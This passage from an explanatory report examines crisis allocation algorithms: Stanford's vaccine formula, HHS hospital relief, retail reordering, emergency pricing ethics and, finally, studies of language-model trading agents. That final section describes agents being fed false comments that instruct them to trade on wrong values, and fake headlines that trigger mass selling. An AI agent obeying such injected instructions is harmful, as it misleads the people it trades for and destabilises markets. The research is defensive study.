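| Resident, 29, on the COVID-19 ward | 20% | 0.02% | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Nurse, 60, on the COVID-19 ward | 20% | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |

Whether the doctor or the resident should rank higher depends on the goal, so Stanford's ranking of those two was not absurd if its only goal was to prevent deaths among staff. But the nurse ranks first or ties for first under either goal. A person's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of death if infected. A formula that instead adds points for age to points for exposure can rank the doctor at home above the nurse on the ward.

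### Why nobody stopped it

Beam suggested a quick test: ask staff to enter their job, age and level of training, then check who ranks highest. Even counting the list by job title would have shown seven residents out of 1,300. Stanford's developers may have skipped this because the rules were simple and they understood every input. As the reporter Karen Hao explained in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), no residents helped design the formula, and staff had no way to report a mistake once it was in use.

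Sehgal told The Stanford Daily that Stanford intended the first lists for review, but that they "became published and interpreted as final". The formula therefore became an automated agent by accident, because everyone who used the lists assumed that somebody had already approved them. In their letter, the chief residents allege that leaders knew of the error on Tuesday 15 December and still went ahead with vaccinations on Friday. Sehgal declined to comment on that allegation and said that corrections began on Thursday morning.

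On Friday residents protested, and by that evening Stanford was vaccinating anyone who queued, until the day's doses ran out. It then dropped the formula and asked department heads to name their highest-risk staff. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose, so the error delayed many of them by days. The delay might have been longer if they had not been able to exchange information with colleagues.

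Other hospitals used cruder rules with better results. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its emergency rooms and COVID-19 units, including cleaners, into one priority group. A surgical fellow there got one of the first appointments by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. A rule based only on workplace makes it easy to see who is left out, though it ignores older employees' higher risk of death.

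A reserve system divides the supply into categories and applies a different rule to each, as *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) explains, so it can serve several goals without combining them into one score. Stanford could have set aside 3,000 doses for staff with the most exposure and 2,000 for the oldest. Too much weight on age could then have distorted only the allocation of the 2,000 doses, though residents would still have been left out of the first group because their location was blank. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that three bioethicists, two of whom had worked on point systems or official guidance for rationing ventilators, came to support reserves during the pandemic.

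### Relief money by past revenue

In spring 2020, American hospitals were losing income from postponed care while their costs rose. Congress provided $175 billion, later raised to $178 billion, for hospitals and other health care providers. It let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) choose the formula, but required the most efficient payment systems practical. HHS divided the first $50 billion in proportion to each provider's past net patient revenue, which is what it earns from patients and insurers after discounts. That revenue totalled about $2.5 trillion across all providers, so each was due about 2 per cent of its own revenue.

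HHS chose this formula to get money out quickly, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. But revenue depends on prices as well as patient numbers, and private insurers pay hospitals about twice as much per patient as Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, does. If two hospitals each treated 10,000 patients, one at $10,000 per patient and the other at $20,000, the first would receive $2 million in relief and the second $4 million, even with the same number of COVID-19 cases.

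In *Distribution of CARES Act Funding Among Hospitals*, Schwartz and Damico (2020) ranked 4,564 hospitals by the share of their revenue from private insurance and applied the formula to each.

| | Highest tenth by private insurance share | Lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Relief per bed | $44,321 | $20,710 |
| Operating margin | 4.2% | −9.0% |
| Uncompensated care, as a share of operating expenses | 7.0% | 9.1% |

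The hospitals in better financial health were therefore due more than twice as much per bed. These amounts are estimates calculated from 2017 accounts, not actual payments. HHS also distributed the first $30 billion based on Medicare revenue alone and let many providers keep any excess, which may have narrowed the gap.

Obermeyer and three colleagues compared each county's relief funding with its needs in a study described in NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*. Among counties with similar funding, those with a high share of Black residents had greater COVID-19 needs. Black patients tend to receive less treatment for the same diagnosis, so the hospitals that treat them earn less, and the formula gave less relief to hospitals that earned less. According to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*, Black communities received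 more dollars overall, partly through grants to hard-hit areas, but less than their needs implied. Obermeyer's team had to estimate many of the payments from 2015 hospital accounts.

In 2019, Obermeyer found a similar error in software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software treated past health spending as a measure of illness, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the error would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

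HHS also made targeted payments, including to hospitals with many COVID-19 cases, and these offset some of the bias. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* (2023) traced about $43 billion of this money to the neighbourhoods where hospitals' patients lived. Outside rural areas, neighbourhoods that were more than 15 per cent Black received about 32 per cent more per person than those under 5 per cent. In the same comparison for Hispanic residents, neighbourhoods with the larger share received 6 per cent less, and in rural areas they received 16 per cent less. Funding per person did not differ meaningfully with poverty. All the correlations were weak, and the analysis excludes revenue-based payments.

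Buxbaum and Rak (2021), in *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds*, also found mixed results across 2,709 hospitals, which had received an average of $25.7 million each. Part of the problem was that cases after 10 June 2020 could not help a hospital qualify for the extra COVID-19 money, so patients who arrived in a July surge did not count.

### Did the extra money buy more care?

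One targeted payment, of $10 billion, went to "safety-net" hospitals, which treat many poor patients on thin margins. To qualify, a hospital needed a profit margin of 3 per cent or less, at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and a score of at least 20.2 per cent on an index of low-income patients. An eligible hospital's payment was

$10 billion × (D × B) / (the sum of D × B over all eligible hospitals)

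where D is the index and B the number of beds. HHS then raised any payment below $5 million to that amount and capped the largest at $50 million. A hospital that met the other two conditions got at least $5 million with a margin of 2.9 per cent and nothing from this fund with a margin of 3.1 per cent.

Such a cutoff disadvantages the hospital just above it, but it helps researchers estimate the effect of the money, because hospitals just on either side are otherwise much alike. Narita and Yata (2021) did this in *Algorithm is Experiment*. Across all hospitals, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 inpatients. Near the cutoffs, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, which Narita and Yata interpret as little or no effect. The hospitals that got more money evidently would have had more patients anyway.

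In *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients*, Buxbaum (2025) also covered the fund for hospitals with many COVID-19 cases, and studied 555 hospitals close to the cutoff for either fund. Those that qualified received about $100,000 per bed, compared with $45,000 for the others. In 2020 the qualifying hospitals' operating margins rose by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the others. Costs rose by about 4.5 per cent in both groups, and Buxbaum detected no difference in staffing, admissions, ventilator use or deaths.

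Neither study shows that relief as a whole was useless. Nearly every hospital got the basic payment, so nobody can compare it with no payment. The neediest hospitals were also far from any cutoff. Buxbaum's data on care cover only patients in traditional Medicare, who account for 20 to 25 per cent of patient days at a typical hospital. Some hospitals may also have wanted nurses or equipment that were not available at any price.

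The law gave HHS little guidance on how to target the money, since it allowed the money to cover either COVID-19 costs or lost revenue. In *COVID-19 relief funding stabilized hospital finances, but didn’t improve patient care* (2025), an interview from the Brown University School of Public Health, Buxbaum suggested that HHS could have attached conditions, such as requiring recipients to join a regional scheme to distribute patients.

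A study in *Health Affairs* was more favourable. It followed 900 hospitals from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that the money had gone to financially vulnerable hospitals and had offset losses without raising profits much, Healthcare Dive reported. The period it covered explains part of the disagreement. From December 2021, HHS distributed 75 per cent of the remaining general funds based on actual losses and expenses, and the rest as bonuses for treating patients with public insurance. These later rounds corrected some of the first formula's bias, but hospitals short of cash in April 2020 had to stay open until then to benefit.

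### Forecasts and empty shelves

Most large shops let software reorder their stock. It forecasts sales from recent weeks and the time of year, subtracts what is already in stock or on its way, and orders the rest. In March 2020 households bought several weeks' worth of toilet paper, flour and pasta at once, while sales of luggage and office clothes collapsed. Some demand for toilet paper also moved from the large rolls that offices buy, which supermarkets do not usually stock, to household rolls, because people were at home instead of at work.

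A forecast that averages many past weeks adjusts slowly to such a change. Empty shelves add to the error, because the software records sales and not the customers who left with nothing. If 300 people want a bag of flour and the shop has 100 bags, the software records 100 sales, the same as in a normal week. The Texas grid's software made a similar error in 2021 when it counted disconnected homes as lower demand. A year later, a seasonal forecast can also wrongly predict another rush in March unless somebody removes the old one from the data.

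A forecast that reacts quickly has the opposite fault. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, and an order placed at the end of one week arrives at the start of the week after next. Each weekend the software orders enough to bring the shop's stock, including packs already on order, up to three weeks of forecast sales. In week 1 customers buy 200 packs, and then demand returns to 100.

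Weekly sales rose from 100 packs to 200. One version of the software extrapolates that rise and forecasts 300 a week, so it sets a stock target of 900. It has none left and 100 on the way, so it orders 800. The other version forecasts 125 a week, the average of the last four weeks, and orders 275.

| Week | Packs sold | Extrapolating: stock at start | Extrapolating: order | Averaging: stock at start | Averaging: order |
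|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 275 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 800 | 0 | 275 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 700 | 0 | 275 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 600 | 0 | 275 | 25 |
| 6 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 275 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Customers bought only 100 extra packs, but the extrapolating shop ordered 700 more than usual and then nothing for six weeks. The glut would last longer if customers bought less than normal while using up what they had at home. A supplier with the same software would see orders jump from 100 to 800 and forecast 1,500 for the next week. Logistics researchers call this growth in order swings from shop to supplier the bullwhip effect.

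Averaging is not always safer. If demand had stayed at 200, the averaging shop would have run out again in week 4 and the extrapolating one would not have. A buyer can't tell from week 1 sales alone whether the higher demand will last, but one who knows that people are stockpiling can make a good guess.

### Amazon's warehouse restrictions

Amazon was short of warehouse space as well as goods. Many merchants store their products in Amazon's warehouses and normally decide what to send, within storage limits. On 17 March 2020 Amazon suspended that arrangement in the United States and Europe, saying it would give priority to incoming household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand products until 5 April. Merchants could not send in most other products, but they could sell stock already in the warehouses or ship orders from their own premises.

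The restriction replaced thousands of sales forecasts with a list of categories that people had chosen. That was sensible when the forecasts were least reliable and a pallet of toys could delay a pallet of soap. But a category is only a rough guide to need, so a merchant who sold only excluded goods might run out of stock within weeks, however much customers wanted them. Amazon began to accept other goods again in mid-April, with limits on quantity. It had to reconsider the rule because it had announced an end date, whereas Citigroup raised a trading limit that same month and left it in place for two years.

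### Harder to notice than a high price

Anyone who saw rice at $60 on Amazon knew something was wrong and could photograph the page or buy elsewhere. A high price may also attract new sellers. A low score on a vaccine list doesn't attract more supply, and the people who get one may never learn their score or who ranked higher. Stanford's residents found out within days because the list named people who knew one another. Patients of an underfunded hospital had no list to compare, and researchers needed national data to find the pattern of underfunding.

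The measures behind these formulas had mostly been used for other purposes without much complaint. Department records were good enough for staffing, and revenue was good enough for accounting. The pandemic made them less accurate measures of need and made any error more harmful. But a measure can also do harm in normal times without drawing complaints. *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* (Schpero and Chatterjee, 2022) examined $24 billion a year in ordinary subsidies for hospitals with many low-income patients. Those payments depend partly on how much care such patients use, and groups that face barriers to care use less of it for the same level of need.

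## Should a pricing agent raise prices in an emergency?

Uber apologised for its higher fares during the Sydney siege, while the Texas regulator ordered a higher electricity price when millions of people had no heating. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is right to raise prices in an emergency. Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly new supply can arrive and how unequal the buyers are.

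### A shop with 100 cans of fuel

Suppose a shop has 100 ten-litre cans of heating fuel. In an ordinary week customers want 200 − 10p cans at a price of £p, so at £10 they buy exactly 100. A cold spell raises demand to 400 − 10p. If the shop keeps the price at £10, customers ask for 300 cans and 200 requests go unmet. If it raises the price to £30, requests fall to match the stock and it still sells 100 cans.

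Now suppose each £1 increase in price brings in five more cans from elsewhere, so supply is 100 + 5(p − 10). Supply then equals demand at about £23, and customers buy about 167 cans.

| | Price stays at £10 | Price rises, supply fixed | Price rises, supply responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per can | £10 | £30 | £23.33 |
| Cans sold | 100 | 100 | 167 |
| Unmet requests at that price | 200 | 0 | 0 |
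| Buyers' total gain | £1,500 | £500 | £1,389 |

A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. The figure for £10 assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed.

If supply is fixed, the increase changes who gets the fuel but adds none. It also moves £2,000 from customers to the shop and cuts the buyers' gain by two-thirds. If supply rises with the price, buyers as a group lose only about £110 and get 67 more cans. Even someone who cared only about buyers would then raise the price a little, because the buyers' gain is greatest at £15, when 125 cans are on sale.

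### The case for letting prices rise

At £30, the cans go to the customers who would pay the most for them. Measured by willingness to pay, the 100 cans are worth £3,500 to those customers, compared with £2,500 if the shop sells them for £10 each to customers chosen at random. *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (Zwolinski, 2008) defends emergency price increases partly for this reason. After a disaster cuts off the power, people will pay more for a generator because they need it more. If the price can't rise, the seller can't tell urgent needs from mild ones, and may sell the last generator to somebody who could have managed without it.

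A higher price also discourages people from taking more than they need. *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (Kominers and Dworczak, 2025) quotes an example from the economist Michael Giberson, in which a family that has fled its home may book two hotel rooms at a capped rate but only one at a higher rate, leaving a room for someone who arrives later. But people who expect prices to jump may stock up beforehand, so the overall effect on hoarding is unclear.

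*Crisis Prices*, by Finestone and Kingston, retells the standard example of the argument from supply. In September 1996, Hurricane Fran left more than a million people around Raleigh, North Carolina, without electricity. Food, insulin and expressed breast milk began to spoil. Four young men from Goldsboro, an hour away, bought 1,000 bags of ice at $1.70 each, rented two freezer trucks and sold the ice in Raleigh for more than $8 a bag. Police confiscated the ice and fined them under the state's price gouging law. *Price Gouging and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Salinger, 2020) describes a similar case from 2005. After a hurricane, a man drove from Miami to North Carolina to buy generators, then sold them for about double what he had paid. Florida's attorney general sued him, and Salinger doubts that the man would make the trip again.

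Zwolinski accepts that an ideal price cap, high enough to attract supply and low enough to limit windfall profits, would do better than an uncapped market. But he argues that no merchant or legislator could work out the right level during an emergency, so it is safer not to cap prices.

Zwolinski also defends the sellers themselves. Nobody would have blamed the four men for staying in Goldsboro, and their customers preferred expensive ice to none. He argues that if it is permissible to make no deal, a voluntary deal that benefits both sides cannot be wrong. Finestone and Kingston call this principle highly controversial. It also fits the ice sellers better than it fits a shop's pricing agent, because the shop already has the stock and would otherwise probably sell it at the old price.

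### The case against

According to Giberson, in *Price Gouging*, the philosopher Jeremy Snyder accepts that markets generally allocate goods efficiently, even after a disaster. But Snyder (2009) argues that efficiency is only a means of ensuring that everyone can get enough of the goods essential to a minimally flourishing life. High prices can defeat that aim, because willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need.

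Salinger generally favours market prices, but he gives an example of how they can harm people who need a product and have little money. In 2020, President Trump suggested that hydroxychloroquine might treat COVID-19. A wealthy person who wanted some just in case could outbid a poorer patient who already relied on it for lupus. The patient might then have to choose between the drug and food or rent.

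One reply is that governments can give poorer people money and still let prices ration scarce goods. The US government sent most adults $1,200 in 2020, and Salinger thinks this made market pricing more acceptable. He concedes that such payments may be impractical after a hurricane, because they would have to reach only the people affected, and quickly.

The argument from supply also has limits. A high price attracts more goods only if somebody can deliver them in time, and it falls again only if sellers compete. Finestone and Kingston describe a lone boat captain who offers to rescue a drowning swimmer for $1 million. The price cannot attract a second boat before the swimmer drowns.

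Finestone and Kingston also distinguish short, local emergencies from long, global crises. After a hurricane, high prices can draw in spare goods from undamaged towns nearby. In a pandemic, nearly every region is short at once, so high prices have to encourage new production, which takes longer, but the crisis lasts for months. Kominers and Dworczak are less hopeful about local disasters, where the price spike may end before it draws in much supply and where governments often organise deliveries anyway. The ice sellers show that some people respond quickly, but they brought about one bag for every thousand people without power. Others might have followed if the police had not intervened.

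When supply cannot grow, buyers who bid against each other mostly raise the price for everyone. Salinger therefore makes an exception to his general view. American hospitals competed for ventilators and protective equipment in 2020, and he thinks a central national system for buying and distributing them would have worked better.

A low price can also be unfair, because first come, first served favours people with free time and a car. A limit of one item per customer spreads the stock more widely, but it gives a family of six the same as a person living alone, and people can get round it by visiting several shops. Searching from shop to shop also takes time and can be dangerous, for example during an epidemic.

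### When rationing beats price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods mathematically in 1977. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, assumes a fixed supply and asks which method gets a good closer to the people who need it most. A household buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price and A and B are the same for everyone. ε is the household's need compared with the average, and λ is how much an extra pound matters to it, which is higher for poorer households. The average of ε is zero and the average of λ is one. The ideal share is what each household would buy at the market-clearing price if all incomes were equal.

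To illustrate this with the fuel shop, suppose demand comes from 100 households, who can buy any number of litres. An extra pound matters one and a half times as much to the poorer half (λ = 1.2) as to the richer half (λ = 0.8). Half of each group needs four litres more than average, and the other half needs four litres less. B is one litre per pound, and A is 20 litres in an ordinary week and 40 in the cold spell. These values give the same total demand as before.

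| Household | Ideal share | Bought at £10, ordinary week | Bought at £30, cold spell | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, greater need | 14 litres | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Richer, lesser need | 6 litres | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Poorer, greater need | 14 litres | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Poorer, lesser need | 6 litres | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Average squared error | – | 4 | 36 | 16 |

In the ordinary week the price gets close to the ideal, and an equal ration would be worse. In the cold spell, richer households with little need buy more than poorer households with great need, and an equal ration is better. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of price over rationing is

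V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. In the example, V(ε) is 16 and V(λ) is 0.04, so the two methods tie at £20. The price works better below that and rationing works better above it. The same inequality therefore does more damage when a shortage drives the price up. But an emergency may also make needs more uneven, for example if only some homes lose their heating, and this favours the price.

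Weitzman deliberately ignores what happens to the money that buyers pay, and his model has no new supply. Kominers and Dworczak include both. They say that price gouging occurs when a price below the market-clearing level would increase total wellbeing. This is the case if

S(λₛ − λ_b) + G(εₛ + ε_d)/p < 0

S is the number of units sold, and λₛ and λ_b are what an extra pound is worth to the average seller and buyer. G is the buyers' total gain in wellbeing. The elasticities εₛ and ε_d are the percentage changes in supply and demand for a 1 per cent change in price. The S term measures the benefit of moving money from sellers to buyers, and the G term measures the harm from lost supply and from goods going to people who value them less.

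Suppose a pound is worth w times as much to every fuel buyer as to the shop's owners. With fixed supply, the left side is 100 − 50w, so a lower price is better if w is above 2. When supply responds, the left side is about 167 − 42w, so a small cut from £23 helps only if w is above 4. Holding the price at the old £10 is then justified only if w is above 16. Someone who thinks a pound matters three times as much to the buyers should therefore support a cap if no more fuel can arrive, and oppose one if more can.

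Kominers and Dworczak conclude that gouging in their sense is most likely when supply and demand barely respond to price, sellers are richer than buyers, the price is far above cost, and poor people still need the good. Masks and hand sanitizer may have met these conditions early in the pandemic. Groceries usually don't, because shoppers can switch to other foods. Even where gouging occurs, a simple price cap may not be the best remedy. For example, a cap that lowers the price of sanitizer from $50 to $40 saves rich buyers $10 but doesn't help people who can't afford $40.

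### Selling some at each price

Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, looked for the best market rules when nobody can observe how much a buyer values a good or how much money matters to that buyer. If the main inequality is between buyers and sellers, the best design resembles a tax. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, and the difference goes to the poorer side in equal payments. If inequality among buyers is large and their market behaviour reveals who is poor, price controls with rationing may be best.

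Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* gives a simpler version. Suppose society values an extra pound more for some people than for others, and poorer people tend to offer less for the good. A single price is best if, when buyers are grouped by what they would pay, the average value society places on an extra pound is no more than twice the overall average in any group. If a group exceeds that threshold, it may be better to offer both a high price with guaranteed supply and a low price with a limited chance of getting the good.

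The fuel shop could sell 50 cans at £30 and hold a lottery for the other 50 at £10. If each customer wants one can, the 50 who value it most pay £30 and the other 250 enter the lottery, each with a one in five chance of getting a can. No customer is worse off than if every can cost £30, and many have a chance they would not have had. The shop takes £2,000 instead of £3,000.

The threshold of two applies when willingness to pay is spread evenly and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A shop normally keeps its revenue, so the case for a high price is weaker when a private pricing agent sets it. Under the same theory, rationing can fail even in a very unequal society if people offer different amounts mainly because their tastes differ, since a low offer is then weak evidence of poverty.

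### Which increases customers accept

A seller also has reason to show restraint because customers may take their business elsewhere. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed people in Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about what they considered fair. Each question went to about 100 to 160 people.

| What the seller does | Share who called it unfair |
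|---|---|
| Raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Raises lettuce by 30 cents after paying 30 cents more for it | 21% |
| Raises peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price goes up | 79% |
| Charges $200 above list price for a car in short supply | 71% |
| Ends a $200 discount on the same car | 42% |
| Auctions the last popular doll before Christmas | 74% |
| Auctions the doll and gives the money to UNICEF | 21% |
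| Raises a tenant's rent by $40 more than planned on learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that customers feel entitled to the price they are used to and accept that a firm is entitled to its usual profit. They therefore think it fair for a firm to pass on higher costs but not to profit from a shortage. This differs somewhat from Snyder's objection, because the respondents were not mainly protecting the poor. Three-quarters accepted a rent increase that covered a landlord's higher costs, even though it would force a tenant on a fixed income to move.

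The peanut butter result matters for repricing software, which can mark up old stock as soon as a supplier's price rises. Economists would usually defend this markup, since the shop will have to pay the new price to replace what it sells. But most respondents thought the shop should wait until the new stock arrives before raising the price.

In the same research, 68 per cent of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised prices while its competitor was temporarily closed. Customers might not actually switch, but some firms have acted as if they would. During a petrol shortage in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed its customers and kept its price unchanged, although no price controls existed or were likely. Its internal documents show that managers wanted to appear fair. Salinger replies that a seller's concern for its reputation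 is no reason to forbid other sellers to charge more.

Americans surveyed in the pandemic were more tolerant of price increases. Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021), in *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, repeated the snow-shovel question in a national survey in spring 2020, and fewer than half of respondents called the increase unfair. The result was similar for the same percentage increase on hand sanitizer. Fewer than one-fifth objected when the store said the extra money would fund paid leave for its workers, and an apology also reduced objections. A limit of one bottle per customer was acceptable to 97 per cent, while fewer than one-fifth thought an auction was fair.

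Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, found much stronger opposition among 7,612 Americans and Canadians in 2021. Given a basic description of a shortage, only 20.7 per cent accepted unregulated price increases. That rose to 43.5 per cent when the description added that higher prices could bring in more supply and that price controls would prevent this. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap between the surveys, since Elias and colleagues asked people to compare unregulated prices with a government cap, whereas Buccafusco and colleagues asked about one store raising its price by a third.

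Higher costs raised acceptance by only 4.7 percentage points in the survey by Elias and colleagues, far less than the lettuce and shovel answers might suggest. But cost accounted for the whole lettuce increase and only part of the increase in the later survey. A seller therefore seems to do best if it can show that the entire increase covers its costs, that it will bring more stock, or that the money will go to someone other than its owners. The surveys told people that these explanations were true, but a pricing agent that falsely promised new stock might gain acceptance briefly and then lose it.

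### What the agent can observe

Supporters of higher prices have to show that the increase will bring in more goods or that high bids mainly reflect need. Opponents have to show that high bids mainly reflect wealth and that rationing will share the goods better. A shop's pricing agent can observe only part of the evidence for these claims.

| What the agent needs to know | What it can observe |
|---|---|
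| How many people want the good | Requests, if it records customers who leave with nothing; otherwise only sales |
| Whether its own costs have risen | Suppliers' invoices |
| How soon supply can grow | Its own deliveries, but rarely other sellers' plans |
| Whether sellers still compete | Rivals' prices and stock, where a data feed includes them |
| Whether people are stockpiling | Large or repeated orders, unless buyers use several accounts or shops |
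| How unequal the buyers are | Indirect clues, such as addresses and past purchases |
| How urgently each buyer needs the good | What the buyer will pay, and what the buyer claims |

Asking customers about their need would not help much because, as Dworczak points out, people will give whichever answer gets them a better deal, whether or not it is true. An agent can do better where it can check a claim, such as that an order comes from a hospital. It can also learn something from a choice like the one between the £30 can and the lottery, though someone who enters the lottery may be poor or may just not want the fuel much.

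A seller with good records can use Weitzman's test, which compares the variance in purchases among customers with similar incomes to the variance among all customers, both at the market-clearing price. If the first is less than half the second, equal rationing matches the good to need better than the market price does. For the fuel shop, the proportion is 80 per cent at £10 and 31 per cent at £30. But few sellers know their customers' incomes, and records from ordinary weeks may not show who needs what in an emergency. An agent with such data could also use it to charge desperate people more, much as the landlord did to the tenant with the new job.

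The agent cannot learn from data how much a pound for a buyer should count compared with a pound for the seller. Its owner or a regulator has to choose this weight, w. An agent built only to maximise profit ignores buyers' gains, which in effect sets w to zero.

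## How do language-model agents behave under market stress?

A language-model agent can read the news in addition to prices. This could help in an emergency. Unlike Uber's software, an agent that read about the siege in Sydney would have had a reason to stop surge pricing. But if thousands of agents read the same news and reach the same conclusion, they place the same orders. Few firms let language models trade on their own, so the evidence comes mainly from simulated markets, where researchers know what each agent saw and what the asset was worth.

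### How similarly do different models act?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly different models trade. It divides each agent's trade into a corrective part, which is the agent's average response to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. Suppose an agent buys an average of 1.2 shares for each dollar by which a share is underpriced. If the share trades at $100 and is worth $120, the corrective part is 24 shares. If the agent buys 30, the remainder is six.

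The remainder is not necessarily a mistake, since an agent may have good reason to react to a trend or to a shortage of cash. Like the valuation errors described earlier, remainders largely cancel out if they are independent, but not if they are correlated. The same formula gives the variance of the average remainder across N agents. Rearranged, it is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of a single agent's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' remainders. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second is a floor that stays the same however many agents there are. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48.

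| Number of models (N) | Variance if remainders were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |

Averaging ten models instead of one removes almost half of the variance, and going from ten to 100 removes very little more. Even an average of unlimited models would be only about as steady as an average of two independent ones. The rows for 10 and 100 come from the formula, which Ross and colleagues checked against their data only for groups of two to eight.

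The estimates come from an experiment in which seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the corrective part and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests had more similar remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

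The link with capability is less certain than it appears from the statistics. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the results. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models even if they shared the same tendencies. And because every model saw the same trends and analysts' opinions, some of the similarity may come from interpreting that evidence sensibly.

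Using several suppliers therefore removes only part of the problem. Ross and colleagues distinguish habits shared by models of one family, circumstances shared by all agents, and noise specific to each agent. Mixing families reduces the effect of shared habits but not of shared circumstances. In their simulated market, the main shared circumstance was that all agents started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. Nagaraj and Lee make a related theoretical argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They show that when agents are built on one model, the model is a common exposure that adding more agents cannot dilute.

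### Accurate information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with a single asset to see how agents' trading affects the price. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. They traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random.

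As language-model agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. In markets with only these agents, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking matched how strongly each model traded in response to a given gap. The agents' similar behavior helped here because they all pushed the price toward the true value.

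In a second test, every agent also received eight comments each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower figure. If the displayed value is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that follows this advice values the asset at about 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy.

The more agents this market had, the further the price moved from the true value. When the agents made up the whole market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed and harmless, but with the false commentary only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did.

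The comments combined a false claim with an instruction, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement. The agents also had no independent source against which to check the claim. Ignoring such warnings would not always be right. For example, when USDe fell to $0.67 on Binance in October 2025, a comment that Binance's price was wrong would have been true and useful.

The simulation is also far simpler than a real market. It had one asset, and trading could not change the true value the researchers set for it, whereas a real bank can fail because its depositors panic. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times with accurate information and three times in the commentary tests. Each market used copies of a single language model, so the results don't show how similarity between different models affects a market. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the largest gap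 with accurate information and the fewest correct orders with false commentary. This fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each of which managed a position in one stock. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading a real hoax press release from 2000, which wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the company Emulex in 16 minutes.

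Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions as these models. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Waddell & Reed's algorithm, by contrast, split its 2010 sale into small pieces.

Agents could also worsen a crash without any false news. When 400 agents used a model that sold as prices fell, a crash similar in size to the 2010 one deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. An automatic freeze on orders and a hard limit on losses, both outside the language model, removed the extra falls. Seven of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed had published code, and none of that code enforced such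 a limit outside the model.

### Agents that ignore the crowd

Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models herd less than people do, meaning that they less often ignore their own information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models.

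Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone sees the earlier trades. In the first version, the price fully reflects the information in those trades, so traders should always follow their own hints. In the second, the price adjusts slowly, so following the majority is sometimes more profitable.

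| | Language models | Finance professionals |
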